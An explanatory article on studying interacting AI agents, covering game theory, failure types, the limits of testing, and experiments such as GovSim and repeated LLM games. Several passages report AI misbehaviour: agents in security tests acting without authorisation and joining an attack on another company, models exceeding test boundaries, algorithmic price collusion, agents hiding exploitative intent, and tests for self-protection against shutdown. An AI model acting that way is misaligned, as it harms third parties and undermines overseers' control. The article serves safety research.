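# Studying how advanced AI agents will interact before they exist: the obstacles and the proxy methods

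## What researchers want to know about interacting AI agents

Research on multi-agent AI risk, a young branch of AI safety, asks whether capable AI agents acting for different people and organisations will cooperate, fight, collude at somebody else's expense, or fail to coordinate even when they share a goal. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal rather than only answering questions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent works in a loop, in which it acts, observes the effect, and uses that feedback to adjust what it does next. Most current agents combine a large language model with ordinary computer code called a harness. The model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. The harness gives the model its instructions, runs the tools it calls, keeps track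 of what has happened, and starts the next round.

An AI agent acts for a person, group or organisation, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the agent's principal. Two assistants haggling over a used bicycle, one for the seller and one for the buyer, have different principals, while a thousand agents searching one company's software for errors share the same one. The distinction matters because agents with different principals usually have different goals.

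Making each agent safe on its own does not remove the risks of their interaction. Much of AI safety research deals with alignment, the task of making a single system act according to the values and preferences of its principal. Hammond and colleagues regard alignment as insufficient to prevent conflict between agents whose principals want different things, because an agent that serves its principal faithfully also acts on that principal's disputes with others. The concern extends to agents with a common owner. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) covers only agents under the control of a single organisation, and its premise is that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents".

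### A game with four players

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A public goods game is a convenient way to introduce it. Four players each hold one token. Each decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to keep the token or put it into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and shares it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed.

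If everybody contributes, the pot grows from 4 to 8 and each player receives 2. If one player holds back, the pot grows from 3 to 6 and each player receives 1.5. The free rider also keeps the original token and ends with 2.5. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 1.

| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |
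| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |

Each token put in the pot becomes two, which are split equally among the four players, so the giver gets back 0.5. A player therefore loses half a token for each one contributed, whatever the other three do. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated. With *n* players and a multiplier *m*, a contributed token returns *m/n* to its giver, so the dilemma exists when *m* is greater than 1 (the group gains from each contribution) but smaller than *n* (the giver loses). If the organiser multiplied the pot by five, the four players would have no dilemma, because each token would return 1.25 to its giver.

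An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. The single-round game has exactly one, in which nobody contributes, because a player who contributed alone would lower its payoff from 1 to 0.5. Full cooperation is not an equilibrium, because any one player could raise its payoff from 2 to 2.5 by not contributing. An equilibrium can therefore be worse for everyone than an alternative that all of them can see.

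Repeating the game can make cooperation an equilibrium. Suppose that after every round there is a chance *p* of another one, and that all players stop contributing for good once anyone has held back. A free rider then gains 0.5 once and loses 1 in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*), so free riding loses on average when *p* is above one third. The outcome in which nobody ever contributes is still an equilibrium too.

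When a game has more than one equilibrium, agents can do badly if they follow different ones. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, but drivers who follow different conventions may collide. Hammond and colleagues contrast such games with two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In those games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent, so a developer can train a two-player poker program without knowing whom it will play. An agent that has to share a road or divide a resource has no such guarantee, and how well it does depends partly on what the others have learned to expect.

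All of this describes players who care only about their own tokens. To find out whether a particular language model contributes, researchers have to observe it playing the game.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and more than forty co-authors wrote the most widely used classification of possible failures for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems. They sort failures by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

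Miscoordination occurs when agents fail despite having exactly the same goal. Two agents competing for a prize that only one can win do not meet this condition, but two members of a team that wins or loses together do. Hammond and colleagues took two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and trained one further on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones. Drivers move right for an ambulance under the American rules and left under the Indian rules used in the experiment. Both models had the same aim and each had a good rule, but in simulated scenes where an emergency vehicle came up from behind, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases. Models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40.

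Conflict, in a broader sense than the everyday one, is any outcome among agents with different but overlapping goals in which at least one could do better without any other doing worse. Wars, lawsuits and an overfished lake are all examples. In the public goods game, the outcome with no contributions is a conflict, although nobody has attacked anybody. The outcome with a single free rider is not, because every change that helps the three contributors leaves the free rider worse off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the low-stakes example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. This is slightly more convenient for one user, but if every diner's assistant did it, the booking system would stop working for all of them.

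Collusion is cooperation that others have good reason not to want. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and where two stations competed, margins over wholesale prices rose by 28 per cent after adoption. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude at drivers' expense. Developers need not intend this, because a program that learns from its profits may learn on its own that high prices are profitable as long as the competitor's prices stay high.

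Progress in AI will probably affect the three failures differently. Agents that communicate well and reason well about one another should miscoordinate less often, as the report also predicts. Conflict and collusion arise from incentives, so greater ability could make them worse by helping agents exploit a shared resource or hide a cartel. Reassuring results with current models on coordination tasks are therefore weak evidence of how future models will behave when their principals' interests diverge.

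Hammond and colleagues see seven risk factors behind the failures: information asymmetries, where some agents know things that others do not; network effects, where a small change in the connections between agents alters the behaviour of the whole group; selection pressures in training and the market; destabilising dynamics among agents that adapt to one another; problems of commitment and trust; emergent agency, where a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has; and multi-agent security, which concerns the new kinds of attack that groups of agents make possible.

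Their main complaint is that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact with one another. They propose, among other things, tests of how well models cooperate, tests for dangerous abilities that appear only in groups, and more open-ended simulations. They also ask for studies of how well such tests and simulations match real-world deployments, since their usefulness depends on that match. The complaint still applied after the summer of 2026, when the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that current evaluations fail to measure what models can do, or tend to do, in groups. It made an exception for the system card of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's document describing the model and its safety tests.

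### Target systems and proxies

The target system is the future group of interacting, highly capable agents that a researcher wants to draw conclusions about. A proxy is something observable today that the researcher studies in its place. For example, Hammond and colleagues write that simulating a large population of the most advanced agents would cost too much, but that researchers might train smaller models to behave like these agents within a restricted domain and study those.

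Any argument from a proxy combines a finding, for example that agents of a certain kind depleted a common resource under certain conditions, with the claim that whatever produced this result will also be present in the target system. A careful experiment can establish the finding without showing whether the claim is true. Most of the work in this field is weaker on external validity, the degree to which a study's result holds outside the study, than on the finding itself.

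Some proxy experiments differ greatly from the situations they are meant to represent. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which a thousand agents chose between two meaningless options. The agents began to agree even though there was no right answer and no reward for agreement. This result is informative about how conventions might form, but much less so about agents that bargain over a contract, where agreement costs one side money. The driving experiment has a similar limitation, and its designers acknowledge that such a simple set-up may not reflect real traffic, which involves complex sensors and continuous control of the vehicle.

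As of late 2026, large groups of AI agents already exist, and they are often copies of one model working for one company. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, listed several such products, including Grok 4 Heavy, which runs a number of agents in parallel on the same task, and Claude Code, which hands parts of a job to subordinate agents. The numbers have since grown. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of security tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had made contact without permission and about 700 had joined an attack on another company.

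Agents with a single owner are also a distinct class for control, because the owner can reconfigure all of them or switch them off. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources therefore gives agents under "singular governance" their own chapter in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026).

Groups of independent agents are at a much earlier stage. Anthropic wrote in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that true multi-agent systems "are still in their infancy". It reported that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with separate goals and no fixed hierarchy. Shapira, Sap and colleagues came closer to the second situation in one respect in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave agents lasting memory, email accounts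 and access to a chat service, and twenty researchers then interacted with them for two weeks, some in good faith and some with hostile intent. Two weeks is still short compared with how long a future agent might manage a family's savings or a firm's supply contracts.

Nobody can yet observe a population of long-lived, highly capable agents that serve many principals, hold resources and compete over high stakes. Each of these properties alters the games described above. A long life makes later punishment and reward possible, as the repeated public goods game illustrates. Many principals mean that goals differ. An agent with resources has something to lose and something to threaten others with, whereas an agent that plays for points in an experiment has neither. A proxy may reproduce one or two of these properties and lack the rest, so researchers use several kinds:

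- Small games: language models play public goods games and the like, with payoffs that the experimenter sets.
- Simulated societies and markets: groups of agents talk, trade or share a resource in a virtual setting.
- Weaker agents and smaller groups: researchers measure how behaviour changes with ability and numbers, and extend the trend.
- Pricing algorithms: simpler learning programs compete in simulated markets and in real ones.
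- Wargames: language models or human players take the decisions in an invented crisis.
- Formal models: theorists prove what ideal agents would do under stated assumptions.
- Historical cases: scholars look for patterns in past conflicts and institutions that might carry over to AI agents.
- Agents already in use: investigators study deployments, field trials and incidents.

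## Why the systems cannot simply be tested in advance

The direct way to learn how a group of agents will behave is to assemble the group and watch it. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources recommends that organisations deploying agents put them all together, configured as they will be in use, in a sandbox (a computing environment closed off from the outside world) and let them interact over many rounds. Testing agents individually is no substitute. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied groups that compete for shared resources, hand work down a chain or decide collectively, and found failures that existing safeguards on individual agents do not prevent on their own.

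A company that owns every agent in the group can follow this advice, at least roughly. Future groups of highly capable agents with many principals present six obstacles. More money and more compute (the processing power AI models run on) would reduce some of these obstacles but not others.

### Testing an agent means building it

Nobody has yet built the agents that matter most here, so a laboratory would have to build them before it could test them. An agent that would be dangerous in the world may also be dangerous in a test. The attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on another company in July 2026 began in a security test. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, after agents in test environments acted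 on the internet without authorisation.

Testers also have to decide whether to lower a model's safeguards. If they leave them on, they may miss what the model could do if a safeguard failed. Lowering them reveals more about the model's abilities but makes any escape from the test more damaging. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that some cybersecurity tests lower the safeguards on purpose. Two of OpenAI's outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries of the test.

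Testing in stages reduces the danger. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues) proposes four stages: simple simulations, sandboxed tests with realistic constraints, pilot programmes under close supervision, and full deployment with monitoring. The aim is to find failures while they are still contained and reversible. This works best when each generation of agents is only a little more capable than the last. It also relies on agents behaving the same way in early stages as in later ones, which they may not do if they recognise a test.

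More money does not remove this obstacle and could make it worse, because a developer that spends it on capability will have dangerous agents sooner. Spending on isolated hardware and better monitoring makes tests safer, but the tests still cover only agents that exist.

### Too many possible groups

A group's behavior depends on its population composition, which is how many agents of each kind it contains. A kind is a model together with its instructions. With *m* kinds and *n* agents, there are C(*n* + *m* − 1, *n*) possible compositions, because each one corresponds to one arrangement of *n* dots and *m* − 1 bars, where the dots are agents and the bars separate the kinds. For example, with four agents and three kinds, "• • | • | •" stands for two agents of kind A, one of kind B and one of kind C. There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose which four of the six positions hold dots, so there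 are 15 compositions.

For 10 kinds and 100 agents, the formula gives about 4.3 trillion combinations. At one second per test, trying them all would take about 135,000 years, or seven weeks with a million tests running in parallel. More computing power would soon fall short, because with 20 kinds the same million parallel tests would take roughly 155 million years. Ten kinds is also a modest number, since Reid and colleagues point out that rewording an agent's instructions or adding a software tool in effect makes it a different agent to test. The formula also leaves out which agents communicate with which.

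If behaviour changes gradually with a group's composition, researchers do not need to test every composition. They could test groups with 10, 20 and 30 per cent aggressive bargainers and estimate the values in between. The large number of possible compositions becomes a problem when a small change in composition has a large effect. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a single manipulated image, in a network of up to a million agents, set off harmful instructions that spread through routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to reach the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubled at each step, twenty steps would be enough to reach a million. Tests on groups without the image would have given no warning of this spread.

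Random sampling is poor at finding such cases. If one composition in a million leads to disaster, more than four million of the 4.3 trillion do. Yet a thousand tests of randomly chosen compositions would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including one. More compute allows more tests, but a good theory of where the thresholds lie would help more.

### Agents that adapt to one another

Even a thorough test of one composition of agents may not give a lasting answer, because agents respond to what the others do. When those responses affect the agent that prompted them, they create a feedback loop, which can dampen or amplify a disturbance.

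Reid and colleagues imagine a retailer that uses two agents. The stock agent has to keep products available, and the cash agent has to limit the cash tied up in stock. The stock agent increases its orders, and the cash agent delays them. The stock agent then marks every order as critical. The cash agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, so the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. A test that ended after the first two moves would have recorded only a mild disagreement about stock levels.

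The four-player public goods game shows how much can depend on early events. Suppose the game repeats and each player contributes if at least two of the other three contributed in the previous round. The first round then determines every later round.

| Contributors in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 4 | 4 | Everyone contributes |
| 2 | The other 2 | The first 2 again | The pairs alternate |
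| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | Nobody contributes |

If two players contribute, each sees only one other contributor and stops, while the two who held back each see two contributors and start. The same four players with the same rule can therefore contribute at a rate of 100, 50 or 0 per cent, depending on early events. This is called path dependence.

Suppose that players who mean to contribute forget to do so 1 per cent of the time. A fully cooperative group recovers from a single lapse in the next round. Two lapses in the same round, which happen about once in 1,700 rounds, move the group into the alternating pattern. One more lapse, which comes about 50 rounds later on average, ends all contributions for good. About 94 per cent of 100-round tests would end before this decline began.

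Several equilibria are often possible because each agent's best action can depend on what it expects the others to do, and different sets of expectations can each be self-fulfilling. Both full cooperation and no cooperation can therefore be equilibria of the repeated public goods game. Theorists have shown that repeated games commonly have a great many equilibria, so observing a group in one of them during a test does not rule out the others.

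Real agents do not follow rules this simple, but programs that learn show similar instability. In Q-learning, a standard method, a program estimates the value of each action from the rewards it receives. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* explains that a single Q-learner will find the best policy under modest conditions, but several learners with partly conflicting goals may cycle without ever settling. In some mathematical models, chaos becomes the norm as the number of learners rises, meaning that tiny initial differences grow until prediction is impossible. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos in the most advanced AI systems. Most of the research they reviewed used small, abstract games with simple learners, so it shows that instability is possible but not that it is common among agents built on language models.

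With more compute, researchers could run each group of agents many times and for longer, and so map its possible outcomes. They still could not tell which outcome a real population will reach, because that may depend on early events that have not happened yet.

### Failures too rare to see

The outcomes that matter most, such as a market collapse, may occur very rarely. A tester who has seen no failures in *N* runs can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to *e*^(−*pN*) when *p* is small. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 per cent. Solving *e*^(−*pN*) = 0.05 gives *pN* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*N*.

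A thousand test runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million interactions. Lowering that upper bound to one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. If each run lasted a day, a thousand copies of the experiment running in parallel would need more than eight years.

This calculation gives too low a bound when the runs are correlated, as they often are when the agents are copies of the same model. Suppose the thousand runs consist of 20 scenarios with 50 repeats each. If all the repeats of a scenario turn out alike, the tester has only 20 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 14 per cent. For weaker correlations, survey statisticians use a standard approximate correction, dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of observations in each cluster and *ρ*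 is the correlation within it. With *k* = 50 and *ρ* = 0.1, the thousand runs count as about 170 independent observations, which gives a bound of 1.8 per cent, six times the original figure.

Correlation also makes failures more harmful once the agents are in use. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models and therefore share weaknesses. The 3,000 failures might then happen within an hour instead of being spread over a year. A bank can correct a few mistaken payments a day by hand, but not thousands at once.

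Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate seen in a simulation by a safety factor, using a larger factor when the analyst trusts the simulation less. This does not work for failures that never appeared, because any multiple of zero is zero. An analyst could instead multiply the upper bound on the failure rate, so that a factor of ten turns 0.3 per cent into 3 per cent, but the choice of ten would be a judgement. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues prefer to try to provoke them, for example by adding a malfunctioning agent or interrupting communication. This finds weaknesses faster than repeating normal conditions, but it does not measure how often they would cause harm without provocation.

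More compute helps considerably with this obstacle when each run is short and uses little of it. But the returns diminish, because halving the upper bound on the failure rate takes twice as many runs without a failure, and repeating the same scenarios will not expose a weakness that none of them triggers.

### Stakes, time and institutions

If an agent loses its principal's savings in a negotiation, the principal may rewrite its instructions, sue the other side or switch it off. Such reactions affect how the whole system develops, but most experiments leave them out.

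Institutions can matter as much as the agents do. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to later research that Hammond and colleagues cite, high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. A temporary halt in trading then interrupted the feedback. A laboratory test of the same programs that left out the rule for halting trading could have produced a quite different crash.

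With enough compute, agents that deal only with one another can get through a year's worth of exchanges in an afternoon, but not if they have to wait for people, courts or deliveries. Short tests can miss damage that builds up slowly. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and checked after each rewrite how well the model could answer factual questions from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. The average drop per rewrite was between four and five percentage points, which a tester who checked only one rewrite might well have accepted.

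More elaborate simulations do not fully solve the problem. Reid and colleagues observe that a more complex simulation can look more realistic in general while becoming harder to match to any particular system. Matching one requires measurements of the real setting, which extra compute cannot supply. Pilot programmes provide a real setting, but staff supervise them more closely than they will supervise the finished system, which can hide coordination problems.

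A well-funded laboratory could give its agents real money to lose, but it could not produce ten years of business relationships or a body of court decisions on demand. The more closely a test reproduces real stakes, the more it becomes a deployment, in which people outside the laboratory can get hurt.

### Models that rival companies keep apart

Agents from competing companies will interact once deployed, but their developers rarely test them together beforehand. OpenAI and Anthropic came closest in June and early July 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half, and OpenAI (2025) published its half under a similar title. Each company tested only the other's released models, through the developer API and with some safety filters relaxed. Anthropic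 could not use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning text, and GPT-5 was not yet available.

The exercise also tested individual models for tendencies such as flattering users, helping with misuse or protecting themselves from shutdown. An agent built on Claude held long conversations with OpenAI's models, but it acted as the examiner and invented the situations. The exercise did not test how a Claude agent and a GPT agent would bargain on behalf of two clients.

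Later plans had similar limits. In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a further testing agreement. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* relayed that the proposal excluded unreleased models and that it was unclear whether the companies had finalised it. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) also described the agreement as incomplete. That month OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026, citing Bloomberg). These reports are evidence of cooperation, but not of joint tests in which the companies' agents interact.

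An outside evaluator with access to several companies could test their models together. Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that commercial sensitivity could hinder this, and suggested that governments help through AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In October 2026 Reuters reported on talks between the companies and evaluators working inside them, in an article The Indian Express published as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators placed at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder to combine the knowledge that a joint test needs.

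Outside investigators' access can be incomplete even after a serious incident. The Indian Express article recounts that the outside investigation of the July attack grew from a planned two days at OpenAI to six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, though they praised the access they eventually got. A month later, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found that much safety testing still took place within the companies that build the models.

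Testers lack permission to run two finished models against each other, though a contract or a law could provide it. Money and compute matter little here, because such a run costs little compared with building the models. Even with permission, testers would not have the instructions and tools that thousands of customers will add to the models.

### What other sciences manage without full tests

Economists cannot rerun a financial crisis, epidemiologists cannot infect a city as an experiment, and climate scientists have no second Earth to experiment on. Governments and companies still use predictions from all three fields. The obstacles above may therefore mean only that research on AI agents has to work as those sciences do.

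Simulations of future AI agents are harder to trust than simulations of the climate. Climate modellers cannot forecast the weather in Paris on a given day in 2060, so they run many simulations from slightly different starting points and predict averages and ranges. Researchers could do the same with agents and report how often cooperation collapses across a thousand runs. But climate modellers work with physical laws that will still hold in 2060, and they can check their models against more than a century of measurements. Future agents will run on new AI models, and there is no comparable record of their behaviour.

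Epidemiology shows that systems with sudden thresholds can still be predictable. An outbreak grows when each case infects more than one other person on average, and shrinks when the average is below one. If a case would infect three people in a population without immunity, the outbreak stops growing once two thirds are immune. The same arithmetic should apply to harmful instructions that agents pass to one another, so researchers could predict their spread by estimating one number instead of testing trillions of compositions. But epidemiologists usually have to estimate this number from early cases, and it changes when people become more careful. Agents and their developers would adjust too, perhaps much faster.

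Economics is the closest comparison, because the people it studies also respond to one another and to policy. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that a relationship found in past data may break down when policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response. Economists can still say with some confidence that a price ceiling well below the market price tends to cause shortages, though they have a poor record of predicting when a financial crisis will start. Their advantage over researchers who study AI agents is that human motives and abilities change slowly, whereas a developer can alter a million agents overnight with one update.

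Agent research differs from all of these fields because the test itself is dangerous. A sandbox test runs the highly capable agents whose behaviour is in doubt, whereas a climate model only simulates warming.

Unlike researchers in the other fields, those who study agents can copy a whole population, restart it from the same moment, change one instruction and read every message that follows. Hammond and colleagues add that theories about how selection shapes artificial agents may be easier to test than theories about living things, because artificial agents can change so quickly. Researchers can therefore realistically establish conditional results, for example that contributions collapse once the share of free riders passes a certain level, long before anyone can forecast what a particular population will do.

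## Small games played by language models

Having language models play small games is the cheapest way to get conditional results of this kind. A few players choose among a few actions, and the researcher sets the payoffs, so the researcher can work out what a selfish and perfectly rational player would do and compare the model's choices with that. Economists have also watched people play these games for decades, so the model's choices can be compared with theirs too.

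### From a payoff table to a prompt

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, started with games in which two players have two options each. They used a program to turn each table of payoffs into plain English. In the prompt, they told the model that it would play ten rounds with the same partner, listed what both players would win for each of the four combinations of choices, and asked it to choose. They gave the options names such as "Option J" and "Option F", because a word like "cooperate" might push the model towards one of them.

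The partner gets a description of the same game from its own side. It may be another model, a simple program, or a copy of the same model (self-play). Once both have answered, the program running the game awards the points, adds the round to the history in both prompts, and prompts them again. Nobody retrains the models between rounds, so they can learn about each other only from that history.

The researchers ran 1,224 of these ten-round games and compared GPT-4 with Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models. They scored each model by dividing its points by the most it could have won if both players had acted in its favour. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.85. A high score does not show that a model cooperates well, however, because a model can raise its score by acting selfishly. In the game that the team studied most closely, two players who cooperate in every round score 0.8 each, while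 a player who exploits a trusting partner throughout scores 1.

### GPT-4 and a partner who defects once

That game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which resembles a two-player public goods game. Each cell below gives the model's points first and its partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Model defects | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that defects in the first of ten rounds and cooperates in the rest. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine. It finished with 90 points and the program with 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated in every round, it would have scored 72 and the program 82.

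This may not have been a mistake, because both players know that the game ends after round ten. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so a selfish player defects. That leaves nothing to protect in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so constant defection is the equilibrium of a game whose length both players know.

But GPT-4 does not seem to have reached this conclusion by that reasoning. It cooperated at the start, which the argument rules out. It also did not change its play in the last round, or when the experimenters varied the chance of a further round, whereas people often cooperate more when further rounds are likely. Its play matched theory in this game for some other reason, so it could easily depart from theory in a game where theory recommends something else.

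Small additions to the prompt had large effects. When the prompt included a note that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again after a defection. When the partner's strategy of defecting once and otherwise cooperating was stated in the prompt, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, for a total of 95 points.

The other game the team examined in detail has two good outcomes, and each player does better in a different one. If both choose football, one gets 10 points and the other 7. If both choose ballet, the scores are reversed, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. People often settle this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played with a program that took turns from the start, it kept choosing the option that gave it more points. The two matched in half of the rounds, so this time GPT-4 lowered its own score, getting 50 points instead of the 85 it would have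 got by taking turns.

GPT-4 could predict its partner's alternating choices but did not use this ability when making its own. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next choice, it got the alternation right from round five onwards. When the prompt asked it to predict first and then choose, it began to take turns.

Asking GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own also helped it coordinate with people. In this experiment, 195 people each played both games against GPT-4, either in its basic form or with the request to predict first. People coordinated more often with the version that predicted, and were more likely to believe that they had played against another person. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores barely changed.

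GPT-4 is unforgiving with one prompt, but adding a single sentence to that prompt changes this, so it would be wrong to call the model itself unforgiving. Agents in commercial use have far longer instructions, written by people who were not thinking about the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Five agents and a lake

Two-player games leave out the problem of free riders who hide in a group. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a simulation called GovSim. In each run, five copies of a model spend twelve months sharing a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-tonne limit. If it falls below 5 tonnes, the fish die out and do not return.

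The five agents can take 50 tonnes from a full lake every month without harming it, or 10 tonnes each. If each agent catches 12 tonnes a month instead, the stock falls to 40 tonnes in the first month and recovers to 80. In the second month it falls to 20 and recovers to 40, and in the third the agents empty the lake. Each has then caught 32 tonnes, compared with the 120 it could have caught by taking 10 tonnes a month for a year.

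Piatti and colleagues ran the lake scenario and two mathematically identical ones, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, five times each per model. The resource lasted the full year in 8 of 15 runs with GPT-4o, 7 with Claude 3 Opus and 6 with GPT-4-turbo. It never did with eight of the other models they tested. With only 15 runs per model, the 95 per cent interval for GPT-4o's success rate is about 27 to 79 per cent, so the order of the top three means little.

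These are 2024 models, and how such results change with ability has to be extrapolated. The weakest models emptied the lake in the first month and so caught 20 tonnes each. Greed alone doesn't explain this, because a selfish agent that understood the rules would have seen that it was giving up most of its own potential catch. In one of several separate exercises, the models had to choose a sustainable catch with no group involved, and their scores accounted for 92 per cent of the differences between models in how long the resource lasted. Many of these collapses were closer to errors in arithmetic than to conflicts of interest, so they are little evidence of how agents would behave if they could do the arithmetic and still wanted more fish than their neighbours.

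The same doubt applies to the study's best-known remedy, which moral philosophers call universalisation: asking "what if everybody did that?" Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that stocks would fall if everyone took more than a certain amount, and the resource lasted four months longer on average. But the sentence gave the agents that amount, which many of them could not calculate themselves, so the improvement may be due more to the number than to the moral idea.

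Conversation helped as well. When the researchers stopped the four most successful models from talking, overuse rose by about 22 per cent. Most of the conversations led to a shared limit at or below the safe level. To test how well such agreements held, the researchers let four GPT-4o agents play for three months, then added a newcomer told to care only about its own profit. The resource survived in 5 of 15 runs, down from 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fall in the average catch per agent, from 66 to 35 units, is harder to attribute to chance. In at least one run, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

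Students at the University of Amsterdam repeated part of this work in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025). The original set-up files did not work, and the original team repaired them after the students ran into the problem. Using only the lake scenario and three runs per model, the students confirmed the broad pattern that large models kept the fish alive with or without the extra sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. They also mixed DeepSeek-V3, a strong model, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, and reported that the stronger model drew the weaker one towards its own restraint. They tried only two mixtures, so this is weak evidence about mixed groups in general.

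GovSim has since become a test bed for institutions. Other teams have added elected leaders, punishments and reputations to commons games of this sort, and *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines whether agents can change their own rules as the resource runs out.

### What a record of choices leaves out

An agent that cooperates for nine rounds may be friendly, or it may be planning to defect in the tenth, and its choices alone cannot distinguish the two before then. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored three things separately: what an agent does, the reasons it writes down before acting, and the messages it sends to others. The study used 24 games and tested 11 models and 50 human participants under the same rules.

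The top models outscored people on results, but people were much more consistent across the three measures. Xie and colleagues also found cases in which an agent cooperated while looking, in its written reasoning, for a chance to exploit the others. Some models reasoned far better than they communicated. In the hardest group of games, DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale, a model built for long reasoning, scored 94 out of 100 for its reasoning and 58 for its messages.

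These scores should be interpreted with some caution. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the written reasoning of the 11 models tested, including its own. A model's written reasoning also does not always reveal what led to its choice. A model may exploit its partner later without having written anything suspicious, and considering betrayal before rejecting it is arguably what a careful negotiator should do.

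Invalid moves can distort the rankings in large tournaments. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition in which 944 agents from 76 teams played 29,571 games. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agents could talk before each choice, the rankings seemed to reflect how well they played. In Secret Mafia, a game about finding hidden traitors, a small number of models made so many invalid moves that others could rise in the ranking by surviving their opponents' errors. It is hard to tell from the final table whether an agent had a poor strategy or failed to write its answers in the required form.

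### The same payoffs in a different story

A framing effect occurs when the description of a game changes how people play it, even though the payoffs stay the same. The effect can be large. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had students play the same Prisoner's Dilemma under two titles. About two thirds cooperated when it was called the Community Game, and about one third when it was called the Wall Street Game. Game theory considers only the payoffs, so it predicts no difference between the two.

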